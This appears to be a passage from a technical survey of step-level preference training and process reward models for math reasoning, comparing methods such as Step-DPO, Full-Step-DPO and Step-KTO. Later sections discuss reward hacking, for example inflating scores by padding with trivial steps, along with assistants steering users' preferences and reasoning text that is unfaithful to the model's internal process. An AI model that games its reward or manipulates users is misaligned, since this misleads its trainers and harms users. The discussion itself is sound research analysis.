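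SFT improved slowly as the number of synthetic problems, $D$, grew. The error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

Next, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and trained the base model on up to four correct ones. This worked as well as SFT on twice as many synthetic problems. Even training on a single self-generated solution per problem beat training on the one from GPT-4 or Gemini by more than a point, probably because the self-generated solutions were already more likely under the base model, so it could learn them with less memorization.

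Adding more correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually lowered accuracy. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent a right answer. In one of their examples, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet and receives another 45 dollars. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but doesn't use this number. It then calculates 100 ÷ 2 = 50 and correctly concludes that she is 5 dollars short. The solution passes an answer check, so SFT teaches the model to write the useless doubling.

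To test this explanation, they collected steps after which the fine-tuned model usually failed and inserted them at random into correct solutions. Every solution still ended with the right answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had supplied the steps, and it often produced similar steps. Training it further on preference pairs that target bad steps raised its accuracy by more than six points.

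DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, and tuning $\beta$ could not fully prevent a loss of accuracy. Pairing solutions whose wording differed as much as possible helped somewhat.

Their own method, per-step DPO, did better. It samples eight wrong solutions to each problem and gives the model five attempts to finish from each step. A step gets a value of 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if all fail. The rejected response is the wrong solution cut off after the first step with the lowest value. Because the last step of a wrong solution always has value 0, this rule finds the first step from which all five attempts fail, just as the first-pit rule does with four.

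Setlur and colleagues argue that several attempts make the estimates less noisy, because most values move close to 1. This is true for steps that the model can usually finish. If a single attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time. But if a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 41% of the time, so the label is close to a coin toss. One attempt would then give a more consistent label, though usually a negative one.

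On both GSM8K and MATH, per-step DPO matched SFT on eight times as much synthetic data. But on the fitted curves, eight times as much data removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Training on correct solutions alone matched SFT on twice as much data, so adding incorrect solutions contributed the remaining factor of four.

The method needs fewer problems written by a stronger model, but it doesn't save computation. If the eight wrong solutions to a problem have six steps each, testing the first five steps of all of them takes 200 attempts. The whole study used about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 processors.

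A fuller version of the algorithm also tests the steps of correct solutions. When it finds a step with a low value, it cuts the solution there and uses the shortened solution as another rejected response. This targets cases like Betty's wallet, where the solution passes the answer check despite a bad step. The fuller version reduced errors on MATH at every dataset size tested.

### The link to reinforcement learning

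Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on step pairs can be equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the SFT model writes two possible next steps after the same opening, and a judge prefers step $a$ to step $b$ with probability $\sigma(A(a) - A(b))$. This is the setting of the original DPO derivation, with the problem and opening as the prompt, a single step as the response and the advantage as the reward. The best model is then again a reweighted reference model:

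$$\pi^*(u \mid x, u_{<k}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(u \mid x, u_{<k})\; e^{A(u)/\beta}.$$

The same model maximizes the objective of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning,

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\Bigl[\sum_k e^{A(u_k)/\beta}\, \log \pi(u_k \mid x, u_{<k})\Bigr],$$

which trains on the SFT model's own steps and gives more weight to those that improve the chance of success. If rollouts succeed 80% of the time after the correct division in the egg problem and never after the false one, the two advantages differ by 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the correct division over the false one rise by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

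The theorem is sound, but most of the experiments do not meet its conditions, because it requires both responses to share an opening. The algorithm behind the eightfold result pairs a full correct solution with a wrong one cut at its worst step, and the two may differ from the first word. In the egg problem, the cut removes steps 5 and 6 from the rejected response, but training can still penalize the correct steps 1 to 3.

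The labels also differ. In the theorem they are partly random, so when the advantages are 0.8 apart, the judge picks the correct division only 69% of the time. In the actual data, the response with the better outcome is always labeled as preferred. DPO keeps widening the margin on such labels, so the final odds depend on when training stops and not on $e^{A/\beta}$.

Finally, the theorem assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm gives each step a value of 0 or 1 based on five attempts. A second theorem in the paper shows that the guaranteed improvement shrinks the more the estimates overstate the true advantages. The equivalence is a good reason to compare steps after a shared opening, but it doesn't describe the method that produced the main result.

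A toy experiment comes closer to the theorem. GPT-2 (125 million parameters) receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the center to a given end point. Two paths leave the center. Choosing the first node is hard because the model has to trace the path backwards, but it can copy the rest from the list. With SFT, the model tends to memorize the first node for each training graph, which doesn't help on new graphs.

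For this task, Setlur and colleagues estimated advantages from five rollouts per step, paired the best and worst next steps after the same opening, and repeated this with the updated model before every training step. When training started from a model with 60 or 200 iterations of SFT, this method sharply reduced errors on new graphs, which further SFT did not. When it started after 580 iterations, it did no better than SFT. By then the model had memorized the training graphs and its rollouts almost always succeeded, so the advantage estimates no longer identified the hard step.

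### Searching a tree of steps

Rollouts from one solution evaluate only the steps in that solution, while a tree search also tries alternatives. Monte Carlo tree search starts at the problem and follows steps that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It then adds several candidate next steps, scores them, and uses the scores to update the value of every step on the path. Candidates that follow the same step continue the same partial solution, so any two with different values can form a preference pair.

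In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the current model writes and evaluates the steps. The trainer collects step pairs from the search trees, runs DPO on them, and uses the updated model for the next round of search.

*CPL* searches over plans instead of calculations. Each step describes what to do next, and only the last contains the full solution. The search tries five first steps and three options at each later point, down to a depth of six. A separate value model estimates how promising an unfinished plan is, from −1 for certain failure to 1 for certain success, so the search does not need to complete every branch.

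Its loss, Step-APO, includes the difference in value between the two steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(u_w) - s(u_l) - [V(u_w) - V(u_l)]\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the implicit reward of a step and $V$ is the value after taking it. In ordinary DPO, the gradient's weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. With a value difference of 0.7, the weight starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.5 only once the margin reaches 0.7. Training therefore gives more weight, for longer, to pairs whose steps differ more in value.

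In the paper, DeepSeekMath-7B was trained with three preference losses on data from the first round of search. The last two columns show transfer to programming (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole solutions | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 |
| SFT, then DPO on step pairs | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 |
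| SFT, then Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Step pairs alone were hardly better than whole solutions. Including the value difference added 2.7 points on MATH, or about 130 problems, which is unlikely to be chance. The gains on the other benchmarks were only 10 questions on HumanEval and 12 on GPQA.

The derivation of Step-APO is less convincing than the result. It assumes that preferences between steps reflect the steps' immediate rewards, but in this setup the reward comes only with the final answer. The preferences in the data reflect the steps' values instead.

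*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) builds step pairs without an answer key. The model writes ten candidates for each next step and labels each one as likely to help or unable to lead to an answer. The search continues from the five best. Every step on a path the search finally selects becomes a chosen response, and the alternatives at the same point become rejected responses.

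The experiments covered three models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and seven datasets, mostly question answering and fact checking. Average accuracy rose by up to 4.3 points, and the trained models did about as well as a full tree search, which took more than 50 times as long per question. The method scored 2.7 points higher on average than SFT trained on the selected paths. The only arithmetic dataset was SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where the trained Llama-2-7B scored 46.0%, against 43.1% for SFT.

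Zhang and colleagues also object to pairing whole paths from a search tree, because the steps that two paths share at the start cancel, so the model learns nothing from them. Step-DPO relies on the same cancellation but uses only one pair per solution. The method from Zhang and colleagues compares alternatives at every step, so the model can also learn which early steps to choose.

### Other ways to choose the branching point

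Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, look for the step that helps a solution most, whereas the first-pit rule identifies the step that ruins it. Their method, Guided Pivotal Optimization, estimates each step's advantage using four rollouts per step and picks the step with the highest advantage. The model then writes new continuations from that point. DPO trains on pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful continuation, while PPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses the new continuations as training samples.

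This makes sense for a hard problem where one good idea raises the chance of success from almost zero to 75%, but less sense for the egg solution, where the highest advantage, +0.125 at step 2, is pure noise.

Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 86.5 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 82.4 | 86.1 | 20.0 |
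| DPO with GPO | 86.8 | 88.5 | 26.7 |
| PPO | 79.6 | 87.0 | 26.7 |
| PPO with GPO | 87.8 | 87.4 | 30.0 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The choice of step seems to matter. Restarting PPO from random steps instead gave 79.9% on MATH, about the same as PPO without restarts. The AIME gains are only one or two problems out of 30. The paper describes the scores as averages of three training runs, but all ten MATH-500 scores for trained models correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 500. This would be unlikely for averages, so the table may show single runs.

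In a small user study, 50 college students read five solutions and picked the most critical of four steps in each. Between 44% and 88% chose the same step as GPO, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This shows that the steps GPO chooses often look important to people, although the other three options were picked at random and may have been easy to rule out.

Results generally improved with more rollouts per step, up to about 12. With this method, PPO training took 1.9 times as long and preparing DPO data took 1.8 times as long. For very long solutions, Yu and colleagues group several steps into one to limit the number of rollouts.

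Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, use no rollouts and instead split a solution at the token the model gave the lowest probability. A reward model scores the eight most likely tokens at that point. The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens begin the chosen and rejected responses, respectively, and the model continues each until its confidence is low again. A "step" is therefore the text between two points of low confidence, and it may begin mid-sentence.

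This point was chosen because the first error came after it in about 75% of wrong solutions. Two unrelated positions would fall in this order about half the time, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem. A model can also be unsure only about wording.

They trained on the same problems as Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO dataset, with these results on GSM8K:

| Model | Before | Step-DPO | DPO on whole solutions | Split at low confidence |
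|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.1 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| MetaMath-Llama-8B | 81.8 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2-7B after SFT | 87.9 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B after SFT | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.6 |

*Accuracy in percent. The whole-solution pairs come from the low-confidence method's own data.*

The comparison with Step-DPO is not quite fair, because each model trained on its own text in the last two columns but on a ready-made dataset for Step-DPO. The new method beats DPO on whole solutions from the same source by 2.6 points for the first model and by one point or less for the others. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, so only the first difference is more than weak evidence of an improvement. Across all models tested, the method gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH over the starting models. It takes little compute if a suitable reward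 model already exists, but someone has to train that model first.

### Where rollouts mislead

Rollouts measure whether a particular model succeeds after a step, not whether the step is correct. A weak model often fails after a correct step. If it has a one-in-six chance of finishing correctly from there, there is a 48% chance that all four rollouts fail and the first-pit rule rejects the step.

This probably happened often in *Self-Explore*'s experiments with Mistral-7B, which solved only about one in six MATH test problems even after training. Increasing the rollouts per step from four to 32 moved the average first pit from step 1.9 to step 3.1.

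More rollouts create the opposite problem, because a model can recover from a wrong step. If it corrects the false division in the egg problem 5% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds in 19% of cases with four rollouts and in 81% with 32. Whenever one does, the rule misses the real error. Looking for a large drop in the success rate avoids this, since a fall from 80% to 5% is easy to see with 32 rollouts.

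The number of rollouts made little difference to Mistral-7B's accuracy. With 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, the model scored between 69.9% and 71.0% on GSM8K and between 17.1% and 17.5% on MATH, and these differences are within sampling error. *Self-Explore* suggests that discouraging a correct step can be useful if the model usually goes wrong after it and has a safer alternative. This is reasonable when the goal is to raise the model's accuracy, but a rejected step is then not necessarily a mistake.

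A stronger model does not necessarily provide better rollouts either. In a smaller experiment with 5,800 pairs, Mistral-7B reached 68.5% on GSM8K when it wrote its own rollouts and 66.8% when DeepSeekMath-7B wrote them, although DeepSeekMath was the better solver. *Self-Explore* attributes this to the chosen text being less like Mistral's own. The stronger model may also have recovered from errors that Mistral could not have repaired. Mistral scored 69.1% when GPT-4 located the errors directly and wrote the corrections, but all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

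Spurious steps are harder to catch if the model has learned to work around them. Setlur and colleagues describe how training can make this worse. If most rollouts contain the spurious step and still reach the right answer, its estimated advantage is too high. Training then makes the step more common, which raises the next estimate further. Counting a step as good when any of several attempts succeeds can add to the problem, because one lucky rollout is enough.

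Luck matters most on multiple-choice questions. Even after a fatal error, a model that guesses among four options gets at least one of four rollouts right 68% of the time, and at least one of eight right 90% of the time. Marking a step as an error only when none of its rollouts succeed would therefore miss most errors on such questions.

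## Training on judgments of every step

The trainer collects step labels once and trains a process reward model (PRM) to predict them. The PRM can then score the steps of a new solution without rollouts.

### Answer labels and step labels

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their outcome-supervised scorer predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right, while their process-supervised scorer predicts whether all the steps so far are correct.

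For the faulty egg solution, the outcome labels are 0 for all six steps. The process labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, because the division in step 4 is the first mistake.

Annotators labeled the steps by comparing each solution with a reference and marking the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. After dropping about a fifth of the data as unreliable, the researchers had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Because they had so few labels, they started the process-supervised scorer from a copy of the outcome-supervised one.

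The type of supervision hardly affected how often the final answers were wrong. With voting over 96 samples, a model trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer got 23.5% of the problems wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained on human solutions. Training on the model's own solutions took one to four tokens of human-written labels per problem, compared with hundreds for human solutions.

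The two scorers also performed similarly. When they selected among 96 solutions from the model trained on human solutions, 14.8% of the answers were wrong with the outcome-supervised scorer and 14.1% with the process-supervised one. Among the correct answers, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively had flawed reasoning. Reinforcement learning with the outcome-supervised scorer gave the lowest rate of flawed reasoning in the study, 3.4%, but this is an average over raters who often disagreed. The rate is 0% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 6.8% counting errors that either saw.

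OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which presents work by Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and others, reports clearer evidence in favor of step labels. People labeled 800,000 steps to create the PRM800K dataset. The process-supervised scorer picked correct solutions to MATH problems more often than the outcome-supervised one, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. Using the process-supervised scorer, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems.

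OpenAI's problems were harder than those in GSM8K, and it had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. Either difference could explain why the results diverged. OpenAI also used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, so its comparison does not show that step labels help in training the model that writes the solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts instead of annotators to label each step, then used the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to select among several solutions raised the scores to 89.1% and 43.5%, so on MATH, selection helped more than training did.

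### Newer sources of labels

Later work has mostly tried to make step labels easier to obtain. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several approaches. OmegaPRM speeds up the search for the first error by repeatedly halving the part of the solution where it could be, which takes about seven tests for 100 steps. FOVER gets its labels from formal verification tools. With ActPRM, people label only the steps where the automatic signals are uncertain. Other methods derive step scores from the log-probability ratios of a model trained only on answers.

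Liu and colleagues divide these labels into those for correctness and those for value, which is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. As with rollouts, a step can be correct but have a low value, or be wrong but have a high one.

Some PRMs only give each step a score, while others first write a critique of the step. Liu and colleagues report that PRMs that write critiques usually choose better among candidate answers than score-only PRMs built on the same base model, but they take longer to run.

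### The Full-Step-DPO loss

The simplest way to use a PRM in preference training is to use it to select the pairs and leave the loss unchanged. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for questions that require looking up documents. Its PRM scores each step on whether it is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it, and these scores guide a tree search that produces the pairs.

*Full-Step-DPO* also changes the loss. It starts from the DPO gradient, written as a sum over steps:

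$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\Bigl[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_i^w \mid x, u_{<i}^w) - \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_j^l \mid x, u_{<j}^l)\Bigr].$$

Here $u_i^w$ and $u_j^l$ are steps of the chosen and rejected solutions, and every step has a weight of 1. *Full-Step-DPO* multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the PRM's score $r$ for that step:

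$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma r_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma r_k}}.$$

High-scoring steps in the chosen solution therefore get a stronger upward push, and low-scoring steps in the rejected solution get a stronger downward push. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter. A loss with the required gradient is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\Bigl[\sum_i \alpha_i^w \log \pi_\theta(u_i^w \mid x, u_{<i}^w) - \sum_j \alpha_j^l \log \pi_\theta(u_j^l \mid x, u_{<j}^l)\Bigr],$$

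provided that the computer treats $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ and the weights as constants when it differentiates.

Suppose the PRM gives the first three steps of the faulty egg solution a score of 0.9 and the last three a score of 0.1. At the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, each of the first three sound steps has a weight of 0.134, and each of the last three has a weight of 0.200. The sound steps still receive 40% of the downward push, compared with 50% under equal weights. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at this setting no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. With $\gamma = 5$, the sound steps' share would drop to 2%.

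The paper describes DPO as the limit for small $\gamma$ and something similar to Step-DPO as the limit for large $\gamma$. The first claim is not quite right. At $\gamma = 0$, each step of a solution with $K$ steps has weight $1/K$, so steps count for less in long solutions, unlike in DPO. In the limit of large $\gamma$, the loss compares the best step of one solution with the worst step of another, and these may follow different openings, whereas Step-DPO always compares two steps that follow the same opening.

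### What the PRM in Full-Step-DPO learns

To train its PRM, *Full-Step-DPO* samples 32 solutions per problem and labels every step by whether its solution's final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues labeled steps the same way for their outcome-supervised scorer. The PRM therefore learns about individual steps only indirectly, from patterns across many solutions.

This shortcut seems to sacrifice little accuracy. Adding rollouts to make the labels more precise changed the accuracy of the PRM's choices among 15 solutions by only about one point. The simple version took 8.5 hours of A100 processor time to prepare. However, for the two strongest models, majority voting chose better answers than the PRM did. Using the PRM to select each step as a solution was being written usually worked less well than using it on finished solutions, perhaps because it cannot yet tell good early steps from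 bad ones.

### Full-Step-DPO against DPO and Step-DPO

The trainer also uses the PRM to select training pairs. For each problem, it takes the four correct solutions with the highest average scores and the four incorrect ones with the lowest, then pairs each correct solution with each incorrect one to make 16 pairs.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
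| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
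| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

DPO's collapse on Qwen2-7B-SFT is probably due to this training setup, since Lai and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and saw a small gain on MATH.

*Full-Step-DPO* beats Step-DPO in every row, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 points on MATH for the two stronger models. Step-DPO trained on Lai and colleagues' existing pairs, while *Full-Step-DPO* took only the problems from that dataset and built many new pairs for each problem. Its lead may therefore come partly from having more and fresher pairs.

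A test on MetaMath-Mistral-7B gives better evidence that the step weights themselves help. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\gamma$ and fell when the weights became nearly equal or concentrated on a single step.

### Step-KTO: labels without pairs

A PRM labels one solution at a time, so its judgments do not naturally come in pairs. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, therefore build on KTO, a preference loss that needs only a good or bad label for each response. With equal weights for both labels, the KTO loss for one solution is

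$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\bigl(\pm\,[\,s(y) - \beta z_0\,]\bigr),$$

with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. As before, $s(y)$ is the implicit reward. The baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference, so a correct solution has to gain more than the model's general drift to lower the loss much.

*Step-KTO* adds the same kind of loss for each intermediate step, using that step's own implicit reward $d_k$, label and baseline. Unlike DPO, it can reward the good steps of a wrong solution. For the faulty egg solution at the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both parts of the loss summed with equal weight, the wrong answer gives every step a push of −0.025. The first three steps are correct, so each also gets +0.025 from its own label, which cancels the push from the answer. The false division gets −0.025 from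 each part, or −0.05 in total.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labels each step, given the reference solution. Each training round uses fresh samples, as in Iterative RPO. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.4% on MATH-500 before training. After three rounds, it scored 63.2% with *Step-KTO*, 60.6% with KTO and 55.4% with Iterative RPO. Iterative RPO had peaked at 58.2% after the first round. Step-DPO reached 56.8% in one round.

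### TPO: ranked lists and step similarity

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, use a ranked list of solutions in place of a single pair. They extended Lai and colleagues' dataset to ten solutions per problem by branching off from the correct solution at various steps. ChatGPT then scored each solution from −100 to 100. The loss compares every two solutions with different scores $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij}\,\log \sigma\bigl(\text{margin}_{ij}\bigr).$$

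The factor $\lambda_{ij}$ is larger when the two solutions' scores, or their positions in the model's own ranking, are further apart. Ten solutions with different scores yield 45 comparisons, including some between two wrong solutions where one is closer to being right.

The margin also contains step weights:

$$\text{margin}_{ij} = \sum_k \bigl(1 + \cos(e_k^i, e_k^j)\bigr)\bigl(d_k(y_i) - d_k(y_j)\bigr).$$

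Here $e_k^i$ is a vector representing the meaning of step $k$ in solution $i$. The cosine is close to 1 when two steps have similar content, so steps such as 192 ÷ 12 = 15 and 192 ÷ 12 = 16 would count almost double. This weighting emphasizes small differences that matter, but also harmless rewordings. It also matches steps by position, so an extra step near the start shifts every later comparison. The weights contain no judgment of whether a step is correct.

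The step weights had little effect in practice. *TPO* raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.4%, compared with 50.9% for DPO. Removing the step weights lowered the average by 0.4 points, while removing the ranking lowered it by 2.4. For DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the drops were 0.3 and 1.2 points. The ranking's advantage may come partly from training on ten solutions per problem, since accuracy rose steadily with the length of the ranked list.

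Outside mathematics, *TPO* also lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.3% after DPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned about programming.

### Models that judge their own steps

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model that trained on its own grades improved over several rounds at both following instructions and grading. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) that this approach works poorly for mathematics and can lower performance. In their version, the model writes long reasoning, judges individual steps and trains on preferences between steps. Repeating this process improved results on several mathematics benchmarks.

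Self-judgment can work if a model recognizes a good step more reliably than it writes one. Like voting, it cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

### The safety argument

OpenAI argues that process supervision, besides raising accuracy, directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, because it rewards each step. Outcome supervision can reward a bad method that happens to reach the right answer. Safer training methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. In OpenAI's experiments, the process-supervised scorer found more right answers, which the company calls a "negative alignment tax". It adds that nobody knows how far this result extends beyond mathematics.

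Uesato and colleagues also argue that judging each step removes an incentive for models to manipulate their own feedback. An assistant trained to maximize its users' reported satisfaction over time could learn to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, because this raises later ratings. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favor such manipulation. This argument is theoretical and can't be tested on GSM8K.

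Both arguments depend on people judging the steps. A PRM trained on rollouts rewards any step after which the model tends to succeed, whether or not a person would approve of it. The safety argument therefore applies only weakly to *Math-Shepherd* and *Full-Step-DPO*, although both produce step scores. Steps can also be harder for people to judge than outcomes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where measuring a finished chip's area and power use takes much less expertise than judging each design decision.

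A model may also write sound steps but reach its answer another way. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activity and that the text need not represent it, especially where a model could have reason to deceive. Rewarding the text could therefore improve the written reasoning without changing how the model works. Their experiments do not show whether such rewards make the text less faithful to the internal reasoning, because the annotators saw only the text.

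### Unreliable scorers

PRMs can be expensive to build and run. Liu and colleagues list the costs of labeling, training, scoring and maintenance, and note that PRMs often generalize poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning styles. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding from ProcessBench that existing PRMs usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models asked to critique each step.

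Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested how much human labels contribute by training a PRM without any labels for steps or answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a 14-billion-parameter language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+ .$$

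If the plus sign has a probability of 0.9 after each of the first three egg steps and 0.3 after the fourth, placing the error at step 4 scores −0.67, and placing it at step 3 scores −2.51. Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and train the PRM to find the error positions with the best joint score.

ProcessBench scores combine accuracy at finding the first error in wrong solutions with accuracy at recognizing that correct solutions have no errors. The unsupervised PRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K problems and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The same language model, judging each solution separately, scored 49.8 on GSM8K and 26.6 on Omni-MATH.

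Better error detection may not make a PRM much more useful. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs, including their own, choose among eight solutions from the same model. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy on three benchmarks, while always choosing a correct solution when there was one would have given 69.1%. Training with human step labels gave no visible advantage. Liu and colleagues also warn that a PRM's accuracy on labeled steps may not predict how well it works in practice.

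### Gaming the scores

A model trained on a PRM's scores can learn to raise its scores without reasoning better, a problem known as reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that answer checking had largely removed this problem and that using a learned judge of steps brings it back. *VeriGate* (2026) also describes using PRM scores as the main reward as risky, since models can exploit systematic flaws in them.

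Lin and colleagues mention that a model can inflate its reward by repeating trivial steps. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the faulty egg solution, with three steps at 0.9 and three at 0.1, earns 3.0. Adding ten trivial restatements at 0.9 each raises this to 12.0, more than double the 5.4 for a correct six-step solution. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes this incentive, because the padded solution still earns only 0.1.

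Gadetsky and colleagues used a reward close to the lowest score, but gaming still occurred. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on scores from a PRM trained on human labels, training collapsed within 50 updates. With the unsupervised PRM, the same model finished training without signs of gaming. For the general model Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually failed. The researchers could not fully explain why the unsupervised one held up better.

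*Full-Step-DPO* is less exposed to this problem because it still uses the answer key to determine which solution is the chosen one, and uses the PRM only to select among solutions and weight their steps. The set of pairs is also fixed, so the PRM doesn't score new text from the model during training.

### Step judgments and answer checks on the same problems

In the first round, *Step-KTO* and the KTO baseline trained on solutions from the same starting model, so the main difference between them was the step labels. The table gives accuracy with KTO, then with *Step-KTO*.

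| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2 → 59.4 | 32.5 → 22.5 | 6.7 → 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.6 → 76.2 | 55.0 → 60.0 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.6 → 79.6 | 60.0 → 70.0 | 20.0 → 30.0 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The two competition sets have only 40 and 30 problems, so their large percentage changes are differences of one to four problems. Across all 570 problems, the step labels increased the number solved by 14, 6 and 12. Any one of these gains could be chance, but all three are positive. The small model also benefited from the judgment of a much larger one, so its gain may not come only from better credit assignment.

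Gadetsky and colleagues compared step scores with answer checks in reinforcement learning, using the same difficult MATH problems for every run. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500 and two harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| PRM with human labels | – | – | 45.8* |
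| PRM with human labels, plus some answer checks | 47.2* | – | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM, plus some answer checks | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

*Accuracy in percent. An asterisk marks models tested at the last checkpoint before gaming set in, and a dash marks runs that collapsed too early to test.*

The unsupervised PRM beat answer checking by 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 points. Its advantage was largest on the smallest model, which had the most to gain from a 14-billion-parameter scorer. The results with an asterisk somewhat overstate performance in practice, because a developer would have to notice the gaming in time to stop training. Liu and colleagues are less favorable to PRMs, citing other studies in which answer rewards sometimes beat them in reinforcement learning. They see a clearer advantage for PRMs in choosing among finished solutions.

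Training with step labels reduced faulty reasoning only slightly more than training on answers alone. Before training, 27.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions with correct answers on MATH-500 contained a faulty step, according to a language model that checked them. After three rounds, the rate was 19.9% with *Step-KTO* and 21.1% with KTO, which used only the answers.

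## Step rewards implied by a model trained only on answers

Process reward models usually learn from labels for individual steps. Some researchers instead use DPO's implicit reward to extract step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions. This reward is a sum over tokens, so its parts can serve as scores for tokens or steps.

### DPO one token at a time

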